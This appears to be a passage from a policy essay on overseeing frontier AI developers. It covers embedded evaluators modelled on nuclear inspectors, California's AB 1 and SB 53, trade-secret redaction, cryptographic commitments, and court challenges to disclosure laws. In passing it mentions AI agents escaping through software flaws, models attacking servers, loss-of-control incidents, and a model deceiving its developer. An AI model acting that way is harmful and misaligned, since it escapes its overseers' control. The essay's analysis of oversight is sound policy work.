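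Bak-Coleman notes that nuclear power has an older model of embedded evaluation. Since the late 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear plants. They work there full time, watch operations, read maintenance records and attend meetings. Federal regulations give them immediate access equivalent to that of regular plant employees, and generally forbid the company to warn its staff that an inspector is coming.

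The nuclear industry pays for most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) inspections, because the NRC recovers nearly all of its budget from fees. But the NRC sets the fees and chooses the inspectors, so a company can't replace one who criticises it. Inspectors normally spend no more than seven years at a site, so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. The NRC publishes most inspection reports and can order a plant to shut down. The evaluators whom AI companies invited in 2026 nominally have similar access, but no comparable authority backs them.

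Resident inspectors can still miss serious problems, and a regulator with the legal authority to act may be slow to use it. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had developed over years while the NRC had inspectors on site. NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the commission let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a desire to limit the owner's financial losses had largely driven that decision.

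Frontier AI would also be harder to inspect than a nuclear reactor. A reactor has a licensed design and fixed operating limits, so an inspector can check its operation against them. An AI company may change its models and internal tools every week, and in most cases no government has set the limits these must stay within.

### California's AB 1

California began to address the independence of evaluators in September 2026. Governor Newsom signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which assess AI systems, and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The laws can help a developer find a qualified auditor, but registering auditors does not stop the developer from choosing a friendly one. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from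 killing us all. No pressure*, reports that Newsom also asked a group of experts whether the state should require embedded evaluators.

AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December, would make audits compulsory for large frontier developers and have the state assign them. It would also change much of SB 53. The table draws on Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), and Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026).

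| | SB 53 | AB 1, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million a year | Spending above $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
| Outside evaluation | Developers describe their own approach | State-assigned embedded evaluators at large developers |
| Risk assessment | As the developer's framework provides | Compulsory before internal use and before release |
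| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 24 hours, under a broader definition |
| Imminent danger to life | Report within 24 hours | Report within one hour |
| Emergency powers | None | OES could order a developer to disclose information, or to suspend a model's training, use or release |

The spending test would cover a company that spends heavily on research before it has much revenue, which SB 53 treats as a smaller developer. The broader incident definition would include the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan argues that people know about those incidents mainly because companies chose to report them, and that public accountability should not depend on that choice.

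If the state assigned evaluators, the developer could no longer reward a lenient one with another contract. How closely the system resembled Gujarat's would depend on how the state chose and paid the evaluators. For example, if officials consulted the developer before each appointment, evaluators would again have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary says that the state would assign the evaluators, but not what records they could see or who would receive their findings. The nuclear rule suggests giving evaluators whatever access an employee in a comparable job would have, including access to the models and to internal discussions of safety. The bill's emergency powers are a strong reason to send urgent findings straight to OES. If an evaluator could report a dangerous internal model only to its developer, OES might not learn of the danger in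 time to use those powers.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is sponsoring the bill with the advocacy groups Encode AI and Secure AI Project, according to Newsweek. Mowshowitz strongly endorses it and expects legislators to fix some technical problems. He lists several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who have welcomed the bill, though their support does not commit their employers. The bill may change considerably before a vote.

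Having the state assign evaluators would not remove developers' concerns about secrecy. A state-appointed evaluator could still leave to work for a rival, and the developer would have less say over who got access. The state would therefore need its own rules on confidentiality and later employment, and would have to enforce them against people it had chosen.

### Are government evaluators independent?

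Government evaluators do not depend on developers for future contracts, but politicians may pressure them. The US government tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department formed in 2025 from an earlier AI safety institute. CAISI answers to the White House, not to an independent commission. A president who wanted to promote American AI companies could discourage it from publishing embarrassing results, and a president in a dispute with a company could encourage it to evaluate that company unusually harshly.

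Officials could influence what the public learns even if evaluators falsified nothing. They could choose which models to test first, delay a report until after an important announcement, or publish findings about foreign models more readily than findings about American ones. Someone who read only the published reports would have difficulty detecting this.

Congress gave the NRC more protection from such pressure. The five commissioners who lead it serve fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. But this protection has limits too. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause.

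California would have a similar problem, since OES is part of the governor's administration. A governor who worried about losing a large employer might hesitate to let OES suspend that company's most valuable model. Fixed terms for the officials who assign evaluators would help, as would a legal duty to publish findings by a set date, with redactions only for specified reasons. Having several evaluators at each company, as the open letter calls for, would also make political pressure less effective, because an official would have to influence all of them to suppress a finding.

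## What may a developer keep secret?

Transparency laws let developers keep a lot of information secret, and mostly let them decide what qualifies. SB 53 allows a company to redact trade secrets from a document before publishing it. The European Union requires officials to keep most of what developers send them confidential. Some of this secrecy protects expensive research or keeps dangerous details from attackers, but some only protects a company from embarrassment, which trade-secret law does not recognise as a reason for secrecy.

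### The legal test for a trade secret

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects business, scientific and technical information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and could not readily discover it by proper means. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, has nearly the same test. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with such matters, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to protect it.

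Under both tests, the value has to come from the secrecy. A rival that obtained a developer's training method could build a better model, so the method is worth more while rivals do not know it. If customers learn that a model failed a safety test, the developer may lose sales, but no rival gains anything it could use. For the same reason, a list of occasions when a model attacked someone else's servers is usually not a trade secret. The line is not always this clear, because US law can also protect knowledge of what does not work. A list of failed training experiments may well be a trade secret, since it could save a competitor millions of dollars.

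California's definition of a trade secret is a little easier to meet than the federal one, because the owner does not have to show that the information is hard for rivals to work out. SB 53 does not define the term, so a developer would probably rely on California's definition.

Trade-secret law gives a company no general right to withhold information from the government. It mainly lets an owner sue people who steal or improperly reveal the information, and the EU directive on trade secrets leaves in place any law that requires disclosure in the public interest. In a 1919 case about syrup labels, the US Supreme Court similarly said that a manufacturer's right to secrecy is subject to the state's power to require "that the nature of the product be fairly set forth". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, repeated this in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs.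 of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). Legislators can therefore largely choose how much secrecy to allow, although the US Constitution may require the government to compensate companies for some disclosures.

### Five kinds of information

| Information | Is it a trade secret? | Good reason for secrecy | What secrecy can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, unless the company has released them | A thief could copy the whole investment and remove the safeguards | Little that a reader could see in the numbers, though examiners may need access to them |
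| Training-data sources | Sometimes | Rivals could collect or license the same data | Pirated books, private records, or questions from the tests used to judge the model |
| Amount of computing used | The exact figure, perhaps | A breakdown by stage of training could reveal the method | Whether a law covers the company, and how fast its models are growing |
| Dangerous-capability results | Test questions and methods often are, scores seldom | Published questions end up in training data, and details can guide an attacker | A decision to release a model despite a bad result |
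| Accident log | Mostly not | Some entries describe flaws that nobody has repaired | Repeated failures, slow detection and harm to outsiders |

Weights are the easiest case, because commercial and safety reasons both favour secrecy, and a company that publishes them can never take them back.

Training data is much harder to keep secret, as xAI found in court. AB 2013, California's law on training data, has no exception for trade secrets. It requires developers to cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of their datasets and whether the data was bought or licensed. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing among other things that the law would destroy its trade secrets without compensation. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports the state, points out that the law requires only a "high-level summary", not datasets, algorithms or source code.

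In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training data law for xAI while the company's challenge continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret. But xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned its data in a distinctive way, and it had acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap. On appeal, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

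xAI's argument is plausible for an unusual source, such as a private archive that no rival has thought of licensing. It is weak for the public web, which every large developer collects. A company obviously cannot describe a secret in a public complaint without losing it, but courts allow parties to file such evidence under seal, so xAI could have been more specific.

Developers have little reason to keep secret the total computing used to train a model, because outsiders such as Epoch AI can often estimate it. They have more reason to keep secret how they divided that computing between the original training run and later reinforcement learning, since a rival could use this information to decide where to spend its money. A law can require developers to disclose only the total, which is enough to show whether a model exceeds a computing threshold.

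In tests for dangerous capabilities, there is less reason to keep the score secret than the questions or the model's answers. A score of 80% on a test of laboratory skills contains no instructions for making a weapon. Rivals can also run public tests on a released model themselves, although they cannot easily measure what it could do before the developer added safeguards. The questions are worth keeping secret so that developers cannot train later models on them. The model's answers may be dangerous if they are good.

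An accident log can contain all of these. If an agent escaped through a flaw in widely used software, publishing the entry could help attackers until the software's makers fix the flaw. After that, secrecy mainly protects the developer's reputation, and it keeps other developers from learning from the failure.

### One passage under SB 53's redaction rule

The text the California Legislature passed lets a developer redact documents it publishes when "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

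Suppose that a large developer drafts this paragraph for a transparency report:

> Before we added safeguards, the model answered 31 of 40 laboratory troubleshooting questions correctly, compared with 22 for expert virologists. Most of the gain since our last model came from 6,000 protocols we licensed from Supplier A. Our filter blocked 193 of 200 harmful requests. The seven it missed used Technique B. Two of our five reviewers advised against release.

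| Detail | Ground the company might give | How strong is it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 of 40, against 22 for experts | Public safety | Weak, because the score teaches an attacker very little and readers need it to judge the risk |
| Supplier A and the 6,000 protocols | Trade secret | Strong if rivals do not know about the licence, though the company can still say that specialist data raised the score |
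| Seven failures in 200 | Cybersecurity | Weak, because the number shows that the filter is imperfect without showing how to beat it |
| Technique B | Public safety and cybersecurity | Strong until the company fixes the filter |
| Two reviewers' advice | None | The advice is embarrassing, but embarrassment is not a permitted ground |

A good published version would keep the three items with a weak case for secrecy and add a note: "We removed a supplier's name and the size of a dataset (trade secrets), and the method behind seven filter failures (public safety)." Readers would know roughly what was missing. A company that preferred to write "We removed sensitive information" could argue that a more precise note would give too much away.

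Instead of redacting the reviewers' advice and the filter's failures, the company could more easily leave them out, because SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments and their results. The company would not have to explain the omission, since the duty to explain applies only to redactions. The omission could break the Act's ban on misleading statements if it made the rest of the report materially misleading, but a short, accurate summary would probably be safe.

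The Act gives readers no procedure for challenging a redaction and does not require OES to review redactions. The developer does not have to file the full text with the state, so a journalist could not get it through a public-records request. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and would first need some reason to suspect a violation, perhaps a report from an employee covered by the Act's whistleblower protections. In Illinois, the auditors who start work in 2028 must judge whether developers have met their publication duties, which should let the auditors compare the redacted and full versions.

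Lawsuits that aren't about transparency occasionally test what a company says about its models. In a copyright case against Meta, the plaintiffs complained that the company had identified only nine magazine issues, from a 17-year period, as training material. A federal judge told Meta's lawyer that this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. But only someone with a legal claim of their own, such as a publisher, can bring a lawsuit like this. A member of the public who is merely worried that a model could help make weapons has no similar claim.

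The rule also doesn't require the company to restore a redacted passage. Once the company has fixed its filter, Technique B may no longer be dangerous, but the company can leave the redaction in place and delete the full text after five years.

### Secrets that the government holds

SB 53 exempts three kinds of documents from California's public-records law: reports of critical safety incidents, summaries of assessments of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, and reports from employees. The legislature said that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reason is convincing while an incident continues, but the exemption has no time limit, so it will still cover a report years after the company has repaired the flaw.

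Federal agencies can withhold more commercial information than trade-secret law would protect, because of a Supreme Court decision in 2019. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country received through the food-stamp programme. The US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold "confidential" commercial information, and for decades many courts had applied this only where release would cause substantial competitive harm. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, the Supreme Court rejected that requirement by six votes to three. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

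An agency may therefore be able to withhold a damaging safety report even if no competitor could profit from it. The three justices in the minority would have allowed withholding only if disclosure would cause genuine harm to the owner's business. A 2016 amendment, which did not apply to the newspaper's older request, requires agencies to foresee harm before they withhold a document, so a requester today might regain some of the access that the decision removed.

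*Argus Leader* applies to federal records, not California's, so it matters when OES passes an incident report to a federal agency, or when a developer voluntarily gives test results to CAISI, the federal centre that tests frontier models. A journalist who requested those records from the federal government would have to overcome this exemption too.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act governs how officials treat the information they receive. The Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act must protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as inspections and national security. They may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it, and must delete it when they no longer need it. But Article 78 does not let a developer withhold a secret from the AI Office, whereas California's redaction rule applies before any official has seen the passage.

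Europeans can also ask the Commission for documents under the EU's general public access law. The Commission may refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours release. Applicants can challenge a refusal in court, but EU courts have let the Commission presume that whole categories of investigation files are confidential, so someone seeking a model report could easily lose. Even so, the applicant would get a reasoned decision from someone other than the developer, which California does not offer when a developer redacts a document.

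### When publication becomes a taking

The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property protected by this rule. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data that it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell pesticides. Congress had changed the rules on publishing such data twice, so whether the government owed compensation for publishing the data depended on when Monsanto had submitted it.

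| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then provided | Could publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | Nothing about publishing safety data | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Secrecy for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After September 1978 | Disclosure of health, safety and environmental data | No |

A company can reasonably expect the government to keep its data secret if it submitted the data under a promise of secrecy, but not if it knew the government might publish the data and submitted it anyway to get a licence. Even where secrecy had been promised, the court would not block disclosure, because Monsanto could seek compensation afterwards.

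The 1972 amendments left "trade secrets" undefined. The EPA thought the term covered little more than formulas and manufacturing processes, but companies persuaded lower courts that it also covered safety data. As a result, the agency could not publish much of the evidence behind its decisions until Congress changed the law in 1978. SB 53 also leaves the term undefined, and no official rules on a developer's interpretation unless the attorney general sues.

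SB 53 is unlikely to cause a taking, since developers can redact their secrets, but its public-records exemption resembles the 1972 promise of confidentiality. If legislators later published incident reports that companies had submitted under the exemption, the state might owe compensation for any trade secrets in them. Legislators could avoid this for future reports by changing the rule before companies submit them. For example, requiring reports to become public after three years would cost the state less if adopted now than after a decade of confidential filings.

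*Monsanto* is less certain support for a law that forced AI developers to publish real secrets. The company received a licence in return for its data, in an industry governments had regulated for decades. An AI developer needs no licence to release a model in California, and the first laws on frontier models are only a year or two old.

*Stolfi* extends the precedent in the states' favour. Oregon requires drug companies to explain certain price increases and lets officials publish trade secrets if the public interest requires it. Companies had made thousands of secrecy claims, and by August 2025 the state had published none of the information. The Ninth Circuit held that the right to sell in a heavily regulated market was a sufficient benefit in exchange for disclosure, and that a company unwilling to risk its secrets could choose not to sell in Oregon. It also reasoned that officials might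 publish only part of a secret compilation of information and leave most of its value intact. The judge who dissented on the free speech claim agreed that the companies' property claim failed.

This ruling rejected only the argument that every publication would be a taking, and left companies free to contest a particular one. PhRMA (2026), the drug makers' trade association, overstated it by telling the Supreme Court that a manufacturer can now never claim a taking. The ruling's reasoning about regulated industries is still broad, though other judges have been less willing to side with states. In 2002 a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand to protect public health.

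In June 2026 the Supreme Court asked the federal government for its views on the Oregon case, and xAI has filed a brief supporting the drug companies. The court eventually hears roughly 70–75% of the cases in which it asks for such views, according to a figure Morgan quotes in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (2026), written for a group that opposes the law. If the justices narrow the ruling, frontier developers would be among the companies best placed to benefit, because they can argue that they had no warning to expect disclosure when they made their early investments.

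### How regulators of chemicals and medicines test secrecy claims

US chemicals law once worked much as SB 53 does now. Companies claimed secrecy and officials rarely checked. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that about 95% of companies' notices for new chemicals contained information the companies claimed was confidential. The EPA challenged only about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of those. The withdrawals show that companies had made some claims they were unwilling to defend, but not that most claims were false, because the EPA had picked the most doubtful ones to challenge.

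In 2016 Congress required companies to justify most secrecy claims when they make them. The EPA must review nearly all claims that hide a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of the others, normally within 90 days. If it rejects a claim, the company can go to court before the agency publishes the information. Most claims expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again, and the first ten-year terms ended in June 2026. Companies generally cannot keep health and safety studies secret, and the EPA can disclose other secrets when necessary to protect people from an unreasonable risk.

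Even after the reform, the EPA keeps many chemicals' identities secret. When it updated its list of chemicals in February 2019, it counted 40,655 in active use and kept the identities of 7,757 of them, or 19%, confidential. Two months later, a federal appeals court upheld most of the EPA's rule for reviewing these claims but found that the agency had wrongly dropped a question about whether a rival could identify the chemical by analysing the product. A regulator could ask AI developers a similar question. If anyone with an account can measure a released model's hacking skills, the developer should not be able to redact the model's score on the same test by calling it a trade secret.

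The European Medicines Agency gives outsiders far more information. In October 2016 it began publishing the clinical reports that companies submit when they want to sell a new medicine. A company can propose redactions and must justify them, but the agency decides. In the first year it published more than 1.3 million pages on 50 medicines. It accepted only 24% of the redactions that companies proposed on commercial grounds, and these affected roughly 130 pages, or about 0.01% of the total.

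In January 2020 the EU's highest court dismissed appeals by two firms, PTC Therapeutics and MSD Animal Health, that wanted to stop the agency from releasing their reports to people who had asked for them. A company has to explain specifically how releasing each passage would harm it, and can't just claim that the whole report is confidential. The judge in xAI's case required much the same.

Medicine makers, however, also have patents and fixed periods of exclusivity, which stop competitors from using much of what they read. US pesticide law similarly gave companies ten years of exclusive use of data on new active ingredients, and required rivals to compensate them for relying on some other data. AI developers seldom have such protection for a training method, so a rival who read about one could start using it the next day. A regulator who reviewed AI redactions should therefore expect to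 accept more than 24% of them.

Review also takes staff. The European agency suspended most of its publications in December 2018, while it moved from London to Amsterdam after the Brexit vote, and resumed regular publication only in September 2023. Frontier AI would require much less review. If ten developers each published five documents a year with ten redactions in each, an office would have 500 redactions to review, or about two every working day.

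### Ways to disclose part of a secret

A developer can often give people the information they need without revealing the secret. The available methods for doing this prove different things, and the most sophisticated one is the furthest from being ready to use.

| Method | What people can check | What it does not prove | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered recipients | A regulator or auditor can judge the full facts | Anything to the public, which has to trust the recipient | In use, for example in the EU's documentation form |
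| Delayed publication | Everyone can eventually compare the facts with earlier statements | Anything before the delay ends | In use for software flaws |
| Ranges in place of figures | Rough size, or whether a figure exceeds a threshold | Changes within the range, or that the range is true | In use in the EU and under AB 2013 |
| Secure rooms | An examiner can read original records without taking copies | That the company supplied every relevant record | In use in audits and lawsuits |
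| Hash commitments | A document has not changed since a certain date | That the document was true or complete | Mature and cheap, but SB 53 does not require them |
| Cryptographic proofs | A stated result follows from secret data | That the data or the test was any good | Research stage for the largest models |

Tiers work best when the law can identify the people most likely to misuse the information. The pesticide law of 1978 opened safety data to qualified requesters but barred the EPA from giving it to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. An AI law could similarly let accredited researchers read test methods unless they work for a competing developer. This would be hard to enforce because researchers often change jobs.

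Delaying disclosure suits information that becomes less sensitive with time, such as a flaw that hasn't yet been fixed. It works poorly if the company alone decides when the danger has passed. A fixed date, with an extension only for a stated reason, would require the company to justify further secrecy, as the ten-year limit does in chemicals law.

A range is useful only if it gives readers the information they need. If a developer reports that it used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, a regulator can tell that the European threshold applies. But the developer could increase its computing fivefold, from 1.5 × 10²⁵ to 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and still report the same range. Narrower ranges, or a duty to report any doubling, would reveal such growth while keeping the exact figure secret.

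Secure rooms let an outside examiner inspect material that never leaves the company's control, but the examiner depends on the company's equipment. In 2024 OpenAI let lawyers for the *New York Times* and other publishers search its training data on dedicated machines. Its engineers accidentally erased the search results stored on one machine. The publishers said they had to redo much of the work, though they did not allege that the erasure was deliberate. Examiners should at least be able to keep a protected record of their searches.

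A hash commitment would be a simple addition to SB 53's five-year rule. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short fingerprint, typically 64 characters long. Changing a single letter produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two documents with the same one. The developer in the example above would publish the fingerprint of the full report on the same day as the redacted version. If the attorney general obtained the full report two years later, an investigator could compute its fingerprint and compare it with the published one. A match would show that the company had not rewritten the passage in the meantime. Under the present rule, the investigator may have to rely on the company's assurance that it had not.

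If the company redacted only the score out of 40, there would be 41 possible versions of the document, and anyone could find the right one by computing all 41 fingerprints. To prevent this, the company would have to add a long random string to the document before computing the fingerprint, and keep the string with the original. It could also fingerprint each redacted passage separately, so that it could later reveal Technique B and prove that the wording was original without revealing Supplier A.

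A commitment cannot show that the company was honest when it wrote the document. Zero-knowledge proofs go further by letting a company prove that a calculation on secret data gave a certain result, without revealing the data. A developer could publish a fingerprint of its weights, then prove that the model with those weights produced a particular answer. Abraham and Bucknall found that customers cannot confirm whether they are using the model described in the safety documents, and such a proof would address that problem.

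The obstacle is the amount of computing these proofs need. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang produced a proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At that speed, proving the answers to 40 test questions would take up to ten hours, which is practical for an occasional audit. Proving every answer from a popular chatbot would be impractical, especially for the largest models, which have far more parameters. Proofs about training are even further from being practical, because training repeats a more demanding calculation an enormous number of times.

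Even with faster proofs, people would still have to make the hardest judgments. A developer could prove that its model scored 12 out of 40 on a secret test, but the test might be too easy to fail or too badly designed to reveal what the model can do. Someone outside the company would have to read the questions to find out.

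## Can disclosure laws survive in the courts and in Congress?

A court can strike down even a well-designed state disclosure law, and Congress can override it. A federal appeals court is considering whether California's rule on training data violates developers' freedom of speech, and members of Congress have proposed replacing the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois with a federal one.

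### The right not to speak

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it protects companies too. A developer can therefore object to a reporting duty as compelled speech. The result depends largely on which test a court applies. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Rules about commercial speech, such as advertising, usually face the intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980), which requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest without restricting more speech than necessary.

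The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose this. It held that a state may compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Several appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, have since accepted other purposes, such as protecting health.

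The Supreme Court narrowed the test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. By five votes to four, the court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own and because abortion is a controversial subject. The majority added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or requirements to disclose uncontroversial facts about commercial products.

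The Ninth Circuit's 2024 ruling for X Corp., the owner of the social network X, is a closer parallel to AI disclosure laws. California required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about such content. The state argued that the law only required companies to describe their existing policies. The court said the relevant question was "transparency into what?" A company that defines hate speech takes a position on a political controversy, so the court applied strict scrutiny and found that the reporting requirements would probably fail it. California agreed in a 2025 settlement not to enforce those requirements, though platforms must still publish their terms of service.

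The table applies the three cases to three duties in AI law.

| Duty | *Zauderer* | *NIFLA* | *X Corp.* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Likely to pass where it describes what the company does | Harder to defend for models that nobody can buy | Uncertain, because setting a risk threshold takes judgment |
| Reporting an accident | Likely to pass, since dates and events are facts | Likely to pass, since the accident involves the company's own product | Likely to pass, except perhaps for a statement that a model "deceived" its developer |
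| Stating an opinion about catastrophic risk | Likely to fail, because an opinion is not purely factual | Likely to fail, because experts disagree | Likely to face strict scrutiny |

Safety frameworks have one advantage over the reports in the X case. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by numbers of casualties and amounts of damage, so a developer does not have to take a public position on what the term means. The developer must still explain how it decides that a model has become dangerous, and a court might see that explanation as a description of a safety procedure, like a factory's, or as a view on a disputed scientific question.

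Requirements to state opinions about risk are the most vulnerable in court. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit blocked a compulsory cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about whether it causes cancer. In 2024 it blocked a California rule that made online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful material. Legislators can reduce the danger by asking what a developer did instead of what it believes. They could require factual statements such as "The model scored 31 out of 40, and our committee approved its release on 3 May" rather than opinions such as "the model poses an acceptable risk". Some danger would remain, since California also described the X reports as factual.

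California's climate laws raise a similar distinction. SB 253 requires large companies to report their greenhouse-gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to report the financial risks they face from climate change. In its *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California rejected free-speech arguments for blocking either law. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit suspended the duty to report risks during the appeal, but not the duty to report emissions. It did not explain why, so the order is only weak evidence that judges object more to required forecasts than to required measurements.

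SB 53 might survive strict scrutiny, because a state's interest in preventing mass deaths is much stronger than its interest in learning how a website defines extremism. California would still have to show that it could not get the same protection by compelling less speech, for example by having inspectors collect the evidence themselves.

### xAI's case against AB 2013

The main test of these principles for AI concerns training data. AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and, as Goodwin (2026), a law firm, explains, covers generative AI systems made available since January 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary on their websites that covers 12 topics:

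- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which may be a range
- the types of data points
- whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate consumer information
- how the developer cleaned or processed it
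- when the data was collected
- when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data, which a computer generates

The summary need not list individual works. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator, who might learn which dataset to search and when it was collected, but not whether it contains a particular drawing.

In its December 2025 complaint, xAI called California's AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. Besides its trade-secret claim, xAI argues that the law compels it to speak.

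In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013, complaining that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). He found that xAI had not shown that the law regulated anything other than commercial speech, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. He thought the *Central Hudson* test fitted better than the more lenient *Zauderer* test, which xAI had proposed, and concluded at this early stage that the law was probably constitutional.

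The ruling was only a partial victory for California. According to LawAI, a research group, Bernal cautioned that xAI could still have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. California replied that facts which help customers choose between models are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state has support from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which 28 scholars and civil-society groups joined. It also has the support of a prominent defender of free speech. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that transparency laws can break technology companies' monopoly on information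 about their own systems. AB 2013 remains in force while the Ninth Circuit considers the appeal.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear the appeal could undo disclosure rules far beyond training data. Whether it does depends on the court's reasoning. If the judges found only that AB 2013 exposes trade secrets, SB 53 would be fairly safe, because it allows redactions. If they held that developers' descriptions of how they build models are not commercial speech, much of SB 53 would face strict scrutiny too. Even a win for California might not help SB 53 much if it rested on customers' need to compare products, because customers don't choose among models that companies use only internally.

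In 2025, the Ninth Circuit rejected drug companies' speech and property claims against Oregon's drug-price law. But if the Supreme Court takes the case, it could change the rules for every disclosure law.

### The executive order of December 2025

The federal government has also opposed state AI laws directly. A budget bill in Congress included a ten-year moratorium on them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. President Trump then tried to limit the laws without Congress, through an executive order on 11 December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list burdensome ones, including any that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. It also put some states' federal broadband money at risk and directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national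 reporting standard that would override state ones.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order, which also did not stop the governors of New York and Illinois from signing their own laws. The order's clearest effect in court was in Colorado, whose AI Act aims to prevent discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. xAI challenged that law on 9 April 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit* (2026), and AI Law Wiki's *News May 07 2026* (2026) reports that the Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side.

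By June the administration's position had shifted. Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call reported that a new executive order had set up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models. That week IAPP's *A View from DC* called the order a pivot toward oversight, at least on national security.

### The Great American AI Act

Only Congress can override the state laws all at once. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would block state laws on the development of AI models. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, report accidents to the federal government and undergo audits by licensed organisations.

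DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could preempt three state laws on frontier developers. Your AI Reference's *Congress Unveils 269-Page Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft would also preempt AB 2013, but that states could still regulate how people use and deploy AI.

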